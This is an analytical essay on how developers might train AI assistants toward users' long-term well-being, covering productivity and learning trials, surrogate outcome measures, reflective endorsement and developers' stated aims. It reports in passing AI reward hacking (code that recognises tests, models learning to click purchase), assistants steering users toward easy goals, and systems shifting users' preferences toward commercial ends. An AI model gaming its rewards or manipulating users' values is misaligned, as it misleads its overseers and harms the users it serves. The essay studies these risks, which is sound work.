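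The economist Amartya Sen developed a related view, the capability approach. He distinguishes functionings, what a person is or does, from capabilities, the functionings she could achieve if she chose to. Someone fasting and someone starving eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and living with others. On this view, a trainee who can write a report but lets the assistant do it is better off than one who can't, even if they hand in identical reports throughout their careers.

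Sen chose not to rely on people's own opinions mainly because people adapt to deprivation. He described a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of widowers but hardly any widows said their health was poor or indifferent. Sen thought the widows were typically worse off in health and nutrition and had learned to expect little. A developer who surveyed them about a health assistant might conclude that they didn't need its help.

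Under such theories, a life could count as good even if the person living it finds it pointless. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that what is good for someone must be something she would find at least somewhat compelling if she were rational and informed. Capability theorists partly answer this objection by leaving each person to decide which of her capabilities to use. But capabilities are hard to measure. An assistant's logs record only what the trainee did with its help, so someone has to test her without it to find out what she can do alone.

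### Time saved in programming

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in 2025 that recorded people's opinions and outcomes for the same work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' work on their open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task.

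| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured times | +19% |

For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 80, and actually took 119. The slowdown was plausibly between 2 and 39 per cent.

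The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew roughly which tasks were long. But they misjudged the difference AI made, probably because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. Their forecast of that difference was 43 percentage points out, and doing the work moved their estimate by only four. Unlike a shopper who discovers her mistake when she unpacks the wrong television, they never learned how long a task would have taken otherwise.

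The programmers logged their own times, so the outcome was self-reported. However, recording how long one task took is much easier than judging the effect of AI across all of them. Programmers who believed AI was saving time would, if anything, have logged AI tasks as shorter, which would have hidden a slowdown.

The participants may have wanted more than speed. After the trial, 69 per cent kept using Cursor, the AI code editor most of them had used during it, and one said that working with AI "felt like less effort". Choosing slower but easier work can be sensible. That would explain why people kept the tool, but not why they thought it had made them faster.

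The trial involved experts working on large projects they knew well, using tools that are now old. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Allowing AI now cut task time by an estimated 18 per cent for the returning programmers and 4 per cent for the new ones, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours," one explained. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

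Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5 per cent of the time on six of them and half the time on the other four. If she keeps those four out of a trial because she doesn't want to risk doing them without AI, the measured saving is 5 per cent, although the average across all ten is 23 per cent. Her refusal is good evidence of decision utility, but it biases the measurement of the outcome. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant would have less of this problem, since every participant would have an assistant. But that comparison couldn't show whether either version was better than no assistant.

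Time saved can also overstate what a person has gained. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was three times for speed but between 1.4 and two times for value, depending on the wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard much faster than was once possible, though it isn't important to the project. Even the value estimates may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains in value. It could inspect the finished work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

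Measuring speed can also miss real gains. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible. Forty-five per cent described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9 per cent described work that had previously been beyond them. If a developer could not have written a program without AI, there is no earlier completion time to compare against, so an assistant trained on minutes saved would get no credit for helping to write it.

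### Practice scores and later tests

Mathematics students are a clear case of people doing better at a task while their ability got worse. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two assistants based on GPT-4. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutor that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. Everyone then took a test on their own. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results.

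| Assistant during practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor version | +127% | No better |

A developer who trained on practice scores would prefer either assistant to none. But the ordinary chatbot lowered scores on the test, and the tutor version made no difference. Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch". Asking pupils for their opinions would not have revealed the problem, because Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who had used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

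AI help doesn't always have this effect. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those without help. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers decided in advance what help people would see, whereas the Turkish pupils with the ordinary chatbot could ask for the answer.

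Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar drawback among programmers. InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as 52 mostly junior engineers. They had to learn Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. They completed two coding tasks, with or without AI, and then took a quiz. The AI group scored 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could easily explain that difference. People who handed the whole task to the assistant did work somewhat faster, but they learned less about the library.

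With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show what people would remember in a month. If the AI group will always have an assistant, how much their lower scores without one matter depends partly on which skill they lose. The gap was largest on debugging questions, and someone who can't find the mistake in a program will struggle to check one that an assistant has written.

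An assistant's logs don't show this loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data cover huge numbers of people but record how they use the abilities they already have, while experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) tried to study learning on a large scale by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Two users can submit equally good programs there even if one has practised with AI and the other has let it do the work. Yao therefore matched the users to the entrants of two international competitions that forbid AI and are supervised in person. The patterns suggest that those competitions admit people who use AI to practise more and exclude those who use it instead of practising. But people chose how to use AI, so those who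 relied on it may have been less able or less keen to begin with.

### Clinical errors and patients' recovery

In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. They measured clinicians' opinions of the tool, the quality of their decisions and the later health of their patients. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, and independent doctors graded a sample of them. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the clinicians who answered a survey said the tool had improved the care they gave.

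The benefit to patients is less clear. In both groups, about 4 per cent said at follow-up that they didn't feel better, and chance could explain the small difference between them. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so reducing errors can lower that figure only slightly. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 4 to 3.5 per cent, a trial would need about 23,000 patients in each group, more than this study had.

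The study therefore doesn't show that the tool failed patients. A developer still has to choose between targeting clinical errors, which a trial of this size can measure, and recovery, which is what patients come for. The graders also worked from the clinicians' records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could reduce the errors the graders saw without improving treatment as much.

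### Why late outcomes are hard to train on

Suppose a developer using reinforcement learning wants the trainee's career to provide the score for an answer about how to structure a report.

1. The assistant answers her in March.
2. She follows the answer, changes it or ignores it, and the developer usually can't see which.
3. A year later, her employer promotes her or doesn't. The developer learns this only if she answers a survey or shares her records.
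4. By then she has had perhaps 300 conversations with the assistant, as well as a new manager and a bad winter.
5. The training procedure has to divide one fact among all 300 conversations, although most of the credit belongs to none of them.
6. The developer has probably replaced the model that gave the answer.

Randomly assigning people to versions of the assistant solves part of this, because the managers and the winters even out between large groups. The number of people each group needs is

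n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the versions in standard deviations. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 per cent. For d = 0.05, n is about 6,300. An effect of 0.05 is realistic, since giving up Facebook for four weeks raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and the difference between two versions of an assistant is much smaller than the difference between having Facebook and not having it. Halving the effect to 0.025 would quadruple n to about 25,000.

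Good information about each person at the start can reduce the number of people needed. If a starting measurement has a correlation of 0.7 with the final one, adjusting for it cuts the sample from 6,300 per group to about 3,200. But if only 37 per cent complete the last survey, as in the study of companion chatbot users, the developer has to recruit about 17,000 people per group to get 6,300 responses.

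Such a trial still compares only two models, but training requires knowing which of the trainee's 300 conversations helped. If all of them contributed equally to the difference of 0.05 standard deviations, each would account for 0.00017. Detecting the effect of one conversation would take about 565 million people in each group.

Scoring an assistant by the results of its tasks avoids most of these problems. A developer can run its code against a set of tests within seconds and score it without asking anyone. A model can still learn an easy way to raise its score, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Even without such shortcuts, a higher score may reflect less improvement than it seems to. When Kongsilp's small shopping models learned from true outcomes, their average score rose from about 13 to about 62 out of 100. Nearly all of the gain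 came from learning to press the button that completes a purchase, which they did in 19 per cent of test tasks before training and 99 per cent after. Their purchases matched the shoppers' requests no better than before.

Anderson and colleagues propose ways to turn distant outcomes into more frequent signals. The method that takes the fewest resources is to score single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. This assumes the behaviour has the same benefits when a chatbot has learned to produce it. The method that takes the most resources is to collect whole series of conversations and prefer those that ended in less regret. An intermediate option is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, and reward each reply for how much it improves the predicted outcome.

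Suppose the predicted chance that a student passes her course is 0.40 before a tutoring session, and rises to 0.55 and then 0.70 after two replies. The assistant gets a reward of 0.15 for each reply, equal to the rise in the prediction. If she passes, the developer adds the remaining 0.30, so the rewards total 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. If she fails, the developer subtracts 0.70, for a total of −0.40. The intermediate predictions cancel out, so the assistant can't gain overall by making them too hopeful. Engineers call this potential-based shaping. If the developer never learns whether she passed and stops at 0.70, the total reward depends on that last prediction instead of the result.

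### Predicting a late outcome from early signs

Economists make a similar replacement on purpose when they can't wait for a result. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a method in 2019 that combines several early signs into a single prediction, which they call a surrogate index. It has three steps:

- In older data that contain both the early signs and the late outcome, estimate the average outcome for each combination of signs.
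- Run a short trial of something new and record only the early signs.
- Calculate the predicted outcome for everyone in the trial and compare the groups.

"The Surrogate Index" tests a method for predicting long-term effects from short-term outcomes, using a Californian job-training programme with nine years of employment records. Data from the first year and a half were enough to predict the programme's average effect on employment over all nine years.

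For an assistant that helps students, the early sign might be the number of practice problems a student solves each week. Suppose that in past years, 60 per cent of students who solved 20 problems a week passed the course, compared with 70 per cent of those who solved 30. If a new assistant raises the average from 20 to 30, the index predicts that the pass rate will rise by ten percentage points.

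The prediction is right only if the assistant affects the pass rate entirely through the early signs, an assumption statisticians call surrogacy. The relationship between signs and outcome must also be the same in the old data as in the trial. The Turkish mathematics trial shows how such a prediction can fail. Among pupils who practise alone, those who solve more problems have probably learned more, so an index built from their results would have predicted that the chatbot would raise test scores. The chatbot raised the number of problems solved by nearly half but lowered the scores. It also affected learning by doing some of the pupils' thinking, which the number of problems solved didn't capture.

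In medicine, too, improving an early sign can make the outcome worse. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs in patients whose irregular beats they had suppressed. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

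These failures involved a single chatbot and two drugs. Training an assistant to raise an index is riskier, because it in effect searches a great many possible assistants for the one that scores highest. Suppose that the true effects of 100 candidate versions on the pass rate have a standard deviation of five percentage points, and that the index measures each effect with a random error whose standard deviation is ten points. On average, the version with the highest index will appear to raise the pass rate by about 28 points but will actually raise it by about six, because the search selects lucky errors along with real improvements.

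In practice, an index's errors are worse than random ones, because some ways of raising the index are much easier than others. An assistant can increase the number of problems a student solves by explaining fractions patiently or by giving the answer, and giving the answer works every time. Few assistants may have given answers before training, so the number of problems solved would have looked like an excellent predictor in the old data. Training would then produce assistants that give answers, and the prediction fails for them.

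A developer can still use a surrogate index to check a finished assistant, as long as the assistant wasn't trained on the same early signs. It also helps to follow a small group of users until the late outcome and to rebuild the index when its predictions are wrong. Each new version of the assistant needs a fresh check, because it may raise the early signs in a new way.

### Who chooses, and what gets left out

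Someone has to choose which outcomes count. If a company trains its assistant to raise users' incomes, a woman who leaves a law firm to become a potter counts as a failure. Nussbaum and Sen, the two main capability theorists, disagree about how to make such choices. Nussbaum defends a single list for everyone, while Sen leaves the list to public discussion in each society. A company could avoid the hardest cases by targeting only outcomes that nearly everyone wants, such as freedom from medical errors or unmanageable debt. It would still have to make the remaining choices itself, but it could at least publish them.

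People also trade health and income for other things. The parent in the tiring job is giving up sleep for her child's education, and mountaineers risk injury and death to climb. One reply is to measure the options people have and let them choose among them. The potter could still go back to law, so on a capability measure she has lost little. This is a good principle, but applying it requires knowing whether a firm would take her back. A simpler method is to use outcomes mainly to detect harm. If users of a new version miss more loan repayments than users of the old one, the developer has reason to investigate, even if it has no view about how much money people should have.

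Rewarding what a developer can measure can also worsen performance on what it doesn't measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people strongly for the measurable part of a job draws their effort away from the rest, so weak incentives are sometimes best. Training can have a similar effect without changing motives. When Kongsilp trained customer-service models on true outcomes, about three-quarters of the successes came from airline tasks, which the small models found easier than retail tasks. The larger model got better at airline tasks, but the share of retail tasks it solved fell from 11 to 6 per cent, and the share of telecoms tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32 to 10 per cent. Training narrowed what the model could do even though every lesson was correct. The airline and retail changes could be due to chance, but telecoms scores fell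 in all six runs across both model sizes.

A balanced set of training tasks might have prevented that. For an assistant that gives advice, training is likely to neglect outcomes that nobody records. For example, a bank records whether a man has repaid his loan, but nobody records whether he still speaks to his brother, who lent him the deposit. A developer could give measured outcomes less weight in training and regularly ask a sample of users about the rest of their lives. The target would then depend partly on opinions again, because the quality of a friendship depends partly on what the friends think of it.

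Collecting outcomes also intrudes on users' privacy. To learn how its advice turned out, a company would want payslips, medical records and perhaps the views of a user's wife. Anderson and colleagues partly accept this objection but say follow-up should be voluntary and collect as little as possible. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which can also shape people's lives, without anyone checking the results. That is a fair criticism of companies, but it doesn't make users' records any safer. A better reply is that the trials need few people. Two groups of 6,300 are about 0.13 per cent of ten million users, so a company could pay volunteers and leave everyone else's records alone. Volunteers may not be typical, though, and people with something to hide from an employer or a husband will be the least likely to sign up. This approach would work for testing an assistant but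 not for training it on every user's outcomes.

### Goals the user states

A middle course is to let the user choose the outcome but use something other than her opinion to judge whether she achieved it. In January, the trainee might tell the assistant that she wants to be able to write a client report alone by June. In June she writes one without help, and a colleague who doesn't know about the assistant marks it. The company doesn't have to rank careers, because she chose the outcome, and the result doesn't depend on how much she likes the assistant.

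Therapists have used a similar method, goal attainment scaling, since the late 1960s. Before treatment begins, the patient and therapist describe five possible results, from −2 (much worse than expected) through 0 (as expected) to +2 (much better). For the trainee, 0 might be a report that needs one round of corrections, and +2 a report that goes to the client unchanged. Because each person's scale is centered on what they can reasonably expect, a developer can compare people with quite different goals.

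Measuring stated goals can also make trials smaller, because effects on a specific problem tend to be larger than effects on well-being in general. Detecting an effect as large as the break-up chatbot's, about a quarter of a standard deviation, takes about 250 people per group instead of 6,300. If the goal is a few weeks away, the developer may get the results while the model is still in use.

A goal can also determine what the assistant should do in the moment. If the trainee asks it on Thursday night to write the whole report, it can remind her what she wanted by June and offer to work through an outline with her. If she had not stated a goal, the same reluctance would just be a refusal to do its job. Anderson and colleagues want an assistant that disagrees to tie its reasons to the user's goals and to leave her free to overrule it or change the goal.

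An assistant trained on whether people reach their goals could get good scores by talking them into easy ones. If it helps the trainee choose her goal in January, it can suggest "feel more confident about reports", which would probably score well. To prevent this, the developer could have her set the goal before the conversation begins, or ask someone else to rate how ambitious it is. People also set bad goals without an assistant's influence. If an assistant helps a man win every argument with his wife, he may end up divorced, and his wife had no say in the goal. Other goals rest on mistaken forecasts, as when someone works for two years towards a promotion that makes her miserable.

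Many conversations have no goal to measure success against. Suppose a widower talks to an assistant every night without trying to achieve anything. Asking him to name a goal would be unkind and useless. An assistant could avoid asking and use goals only for people who volunteer them.

Goals also change, and the records don't show why. In April the trainee may tell the assistant that she has lost interest in writing reports and wants to move into design. She may have learned something about herself, or she may have had a discouraging week. If the developer counts the abandoned goal as a failure, training will favour assistants that hold people to plans they have outgrown. If the developer leaves it out, an assistant can improve its record by encouraging people to give up whenever they are struggling. To score her case correctly, the developer would need to know whether she would still want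 the change after thinking it over.

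## What people endorse on reflection

When the trainee gives up on report-writing and says she would rather move into design, a developer could ask whether she would approve of the change after informed and unhurried thought. The same question might settle other conflicts. In the case of the resignation letter, a developer who aims at reflective endorsement lets the woman decide how much her relief, her memory of the night and her later career each matter, provided she knows the facts and has calmed down.

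### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have another desire. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes has both. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to be the one he acts on. His unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it.

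Users of companion chatbots may differ in the same way. Someone who sets a nightly limit and keeps overriding it resembles the unwilling addict, while some of those who protested over GPT-4o defended their attachment to it. Asking users whether they want to have the desire for the chatbot might distinguish the two groups.

However, Frankfurt was explaining free will rather than what is good for people, and a second-order desire can be as ill-informed as any other. Someone with an eating disorder, for example, may wish she never felt hungry. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it has no special authority. Appealing to a third-order desire repeats the problem. A theory of reflective endorsement therefore also has to specify what counts as reflecting well.

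### The advisor test

Peter Railton proposed such conditions in 1986. On his account, something is good for a person exactly when she would want her actual self to want it, if she were considering the matter as her own ideal advisor. The advisor is the same person under three conditions:

- She has full and vivid knowledge of herself, her circumstances and what would follow from each option.
- She makes no errors of reasoning, including about how to achieve her own ends.
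- She asks what she would want if she were back in her actual position, with all its limits.

In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him, even if he would choose milk.

The third condition matters because an action that suits the advisor may not suit the person. A calm, fully informed version of the woman with the letter might go to her manager's office and talk the quarrel over. The actual woman would probably start shouting if she went, so her advisor might prefer her to go to bed instead.

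By this test, one reply from an assistant is better than another if the user's ideal advisor would want her to receive it. The test doesn't always favour caution. An advisor who knew that the woman would soon find a better job, and would otherwise stay for another miserable year, might want the assistant to polish the letter. The advisor would also weigh the hour of relief against the later memory, so the test lets the person concerned decide how much each counts. An objective-list theorist would still object that someone's advisor might approve of a life without friends.

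### The stranger and the thousand lives

David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could have the knowledge the advisor is supposed to have. To compare two lives, she would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on ignorance of others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who knows little of what the rest of society offers. The advisor can't experience that life while remembering the alternatives. She could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But then she would be comparing the lives from memory, and people make mistakes when they compare even two minutes in cold water from memory.

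Connie Rosati added in 1995 that absorbing so much experience would change the advisor's character. Someone who has vividly experienced being devout, cynical, timid and reckless may no longer share the temperament of the user she is advising. The user could reasonably ask why she should care what someone so different wants for her. Sobel raised the more disturbing possibility that the advisor might see an ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and want it to end.

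The best reply for an assistant's purposes is to require much less information. To judge a resignation letter, the woman needs to know about her savings, her chances of finding work and how her feelings are likely to change, but she doesn't need to have lived as a nun. This reply works less well for a choice such as having a child, which may change what she values.

Railton's third condition partly answers the worry about pity, since the advisor must imagine living the actual person's life instead of judging it from above. Rosati herself suggested in 1996 that the conditions should be ones the person would accept when she is thinking normally. The woman might say that she trusts what she thinks on a Sunday morning with her bank statement in front of her, and doesn't care what she would think after living a thousand lives. A developer who uses this standard gives up the perfect advisor but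 can ask the woman a question she is able to answer.

Robert Sugden's doubt about inner preferences applies here too, because reflection may create a preference instead of uncovering one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) says that preferences often form this way, and describes using a language model to help people work out through dialogue how an AI agent should act. Their answers should be more considered than a click, but the model's questions could lead them towards particular answers.

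*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) defines an assistant as reflectively endorsed if the person, looking back with the preferences she has at the end, would not much prefer some readily available alternative. But she may not be informed or calm when she looks back, and the assistant may have changed her preferences by then. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other requirements, including limits on manipulation.

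### When the assistant changes the judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but they turn him into a believer, and he then rates each further showing at +100.

Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0 and the system makes ten choices. The better policy then depends on which of Bob's judgments count.

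| Whose judgment counts | Conspiracy theories every time | Doing nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | −100 + (9 × 100) = +800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end, applied to every step | 10 × 100 = +1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start, applied to every step | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 |

A survey at the end would use the second standard. Bob would sincerely say he was glad to have seen all of it, including the first showing, which he hated at the time. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human ratings is closest to this standard, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

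Using Bob's original judgment protects him here. But if he had already been a believer when the developer recorded his preferences, the same rule would keep him one, even if he later began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. If his original ambition is the standard, the assistant should keep encouraging him for the rest of his life.

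A reader can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are welcome. If the system showed Bob opera instead, and he hated the first evening and loved the next nine, the table would be identical, but most people would think the system had done him a favour.

One proposal by Carroll and colleagues permits a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. That rules out the conspiracy theories, but also the opera. They compared eight standards, and each either risked rewarding influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be much use. They deliberately use simple examples in which the system knows exactly what each version of Bob wants. A real developer would have to estimate that as well.

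Waiting longer for a verdict can make the problem worse. By Bob's judgment at each step, the gains from converting him equal the losses after two steps and exceed them from the third. An assistant has far more time to change a user's values before a survey a year later than before a thumbs-up given within seconds. Short delays encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which wins attention at once but loses trust later. So a developer who replaces the thumbs-up with a yearly survey may get a better-informed verdict, but also gives the assistant more opportunity to influence the user.

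*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations made people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient, depending on their group, and the shift lasted at least 14 days. The researchers set out to change people's minds, which an ordinary assistant may never try to do, and judging an act more harshly is a smaller change than becoming a different person. Even so, people surveyed two weeks after a conversation could report judgments that the conversation had altered.

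A company might benefit from such changes if they led users to endorse what it wanted to sell them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually moves users' wishes towards its own ends, which may be commercial.

One response is to examine how a preference arose as well as whether the person approves of it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) asks whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. Bob the opera lover could pass all four tests. Bob the conspiracy theorist might fail the last if he treats every counterargument as part of the conspiracy. These tests distinguish the two cases better than approval does, but to apply them a developer would need to know much more about Bob than one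 survey question could reveal.

### Holding to old values or following new ones

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers the same difficulty for a personal AI adviser. The adviser keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and tries to bring the first closer to the second. Suppose she has said she wants to be a vegetarian, then asks whether to eat a meat dish a generous host has offered her. The adviser mentions her aim, and she replies that this isn't who she wants to be.

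The adviser may have misunderstood her from the beginning, or she may have changed her mind. She may also still believe that eating meat is wrong and be making an excuse because the dish smells good. An adviser would ignore a real change of mind if it always held her to her original values, and would accept every excuse if it always followed her latest statement.

Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser says why it doubts her, and she explains what has changed. It asks for a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, important and apparently unprompted. If she feels she has let herself down, that suggests weakness of will, whereas a sense that the old aim has become foreign to her suggests a real change. If the adviser can't tell which it is, it waits before revising its picture of her.

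Lang thinks the adviser should by default side with the values the user has endorsed after deliberation, but he notes that these values can be wrong. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, and an adviser that followed Huck's considered values might have told him to turn Jim in.

The adviser might ask the trainee what happened in April. If she has spent three weekends designing posters and lost track of time, she has probably learned something about herself. If her manager harshly criticised her report yesterday, the adviser could reasonably ask again next week. This seems a good way to treat her, although it favours people who explain themselves well, who may also be good at making excuses.

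Lang acknowledges that a user may believe what the adviser tells her about herself, even when it is false, and then make it true by acting on it. He suggests a restrained style by default, and points out that friends and advertisers influence people's values too. But a company can adjust an assistant, unlike a friend, after thousands of conversations to raise a score. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. It also notes that an AI agent could acquire a hidden incentive to make its user's preferences more predictable, so an adviser that resists changes in its user's values isn't neutral either.

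### What developers say they aim at

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published several aims that correspond to different notions of what is good for a user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) is a shorter post for the public.

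| Stated aim | Closest notion | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: what the user wants from this interaction | Decision utility | Ratings and comparisons of replies match it fairly well |
| Anthropic: the goal behind the request | Task outcome | Tests can show whether code works, but not whether advice did |
| Anthropic: the user's "long-term flourishing" | Life outcomes or evaluated well-being | Ratings of risk in single conversations with Claude match it only loosely |
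| OpenAI: users leave "having done what you came for" | Task outcome | The post gives no figures |
| OpenAI: users return daily, weekly or monthly | Decision utility | Return visits match it exactly, but the post gives no figures |
| OpenAI: usefulness over the long term | Task and life outcomes | The four-week ChatGPT trial measured loneliness and dependence instead |

Anthropic also wants Claude to respect the user's right to make decisions about her own life. This right limits how Claude may pursue the other aims, though it isn't a kind of utility itself. The constitution leaves Claude to balance all of them in each case. The constitution comes closest to the advisor test when it discusses dependence, because it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

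Sharma and colleagues came closest to measuring what people endorse on reflection. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, a woman who wants to protect a forest might ask an assistant to draft her comment on a building plan, then submit it even though it doesn't express her view. Transcripts seldom show what people value, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. To measure endorsement, someone would have to show her the comment later and ask whether it expressed her view.

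OpenAI's aims can conflict. The company treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Someone whose problem ChatGPT has solved may have no reason to come back. OpenAI also expects people whom ChatGPT really helps to subscribe for the long term, but long-term subscribers aren't necessarily people it has helped.

The post comes closer to reflective endorsement when it discusses personal decisions. If someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons without giving an answer. In 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI similarly asked models to help users rather than flatter them, and to raise concerns while respecting the user's final decision. Tests for sycophancy can check whether a model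 flatters users, but not whether the woman would stand by her decision in a year. OpenAI's overall test is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That test replaces the user's judgment with the judgment of people who care about her.

### A mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues would let users decide in advance how much an assistant should challenge them. Their proposed mode for long-term well-being has three roles. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her when it matters. The concierge would polish the resignation letter, the collaborator might ask what she wants to happen next, and the coach might tell her to wait until morning. The company would have to disclose what each mode optimises for and repeat its evaluations after every major update.

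This partly answers the charge of paternalism, because a woman who has asked for a coach can hardly complain that it disagrees with her. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can still steer people's choices. The word "coach" also covers many views about how to live, and she may have agreed to only a few of them.

Present bias is a more serious difficulty, and it isn't among the objections Anderson and colleagues discuss. Suppose the coach's questions lose the trainee 3 points now, through effort and annoyance, and gain her 4 points later. With β = 0.6, she values the coach on Sunday at 0.6 × (4 − 3) = +0.6 and selects it for the week. On Thursday night, with the report due, she values it at (0.6 × 4) − 3 = −0.6 and switches to the concierge. Anderson and colleagues want users to be able to override or downgrade the mode, to protect against paternalism, but this also lets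 her drop the coach at the very time she had wanted its help.

Some evidence suggests that people would choose badly in the moment. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three assistants, more than half chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose right after talking to it, and the assistants weren't labelled, so they might have chosen differently if they had decided later from a plain description of each one.

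It would help to delay a change of mode until the next morning, as the social media experiment did with its limits. The drawback and the benefit would then both lie in the future, and the trainee would keep the assistant in coaching mode. But the same delay would leave someone whose father has just died with a coach all night. The developer could let people in distress switch immediately, or shorten the delay to ten minutes for everyone.

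People who most need a challenge may never select the well-being mode. A man who believes that he and his chatbot have discovered a new physics is unlikely to ask for a coach. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the assistant watch for signs such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty on weak evidence, then point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode. But they propose this only for users in the well-being mode, which he hasn't turned on. Extending it to everyone would include him, but it would also mean monitoring people who never asked for it.

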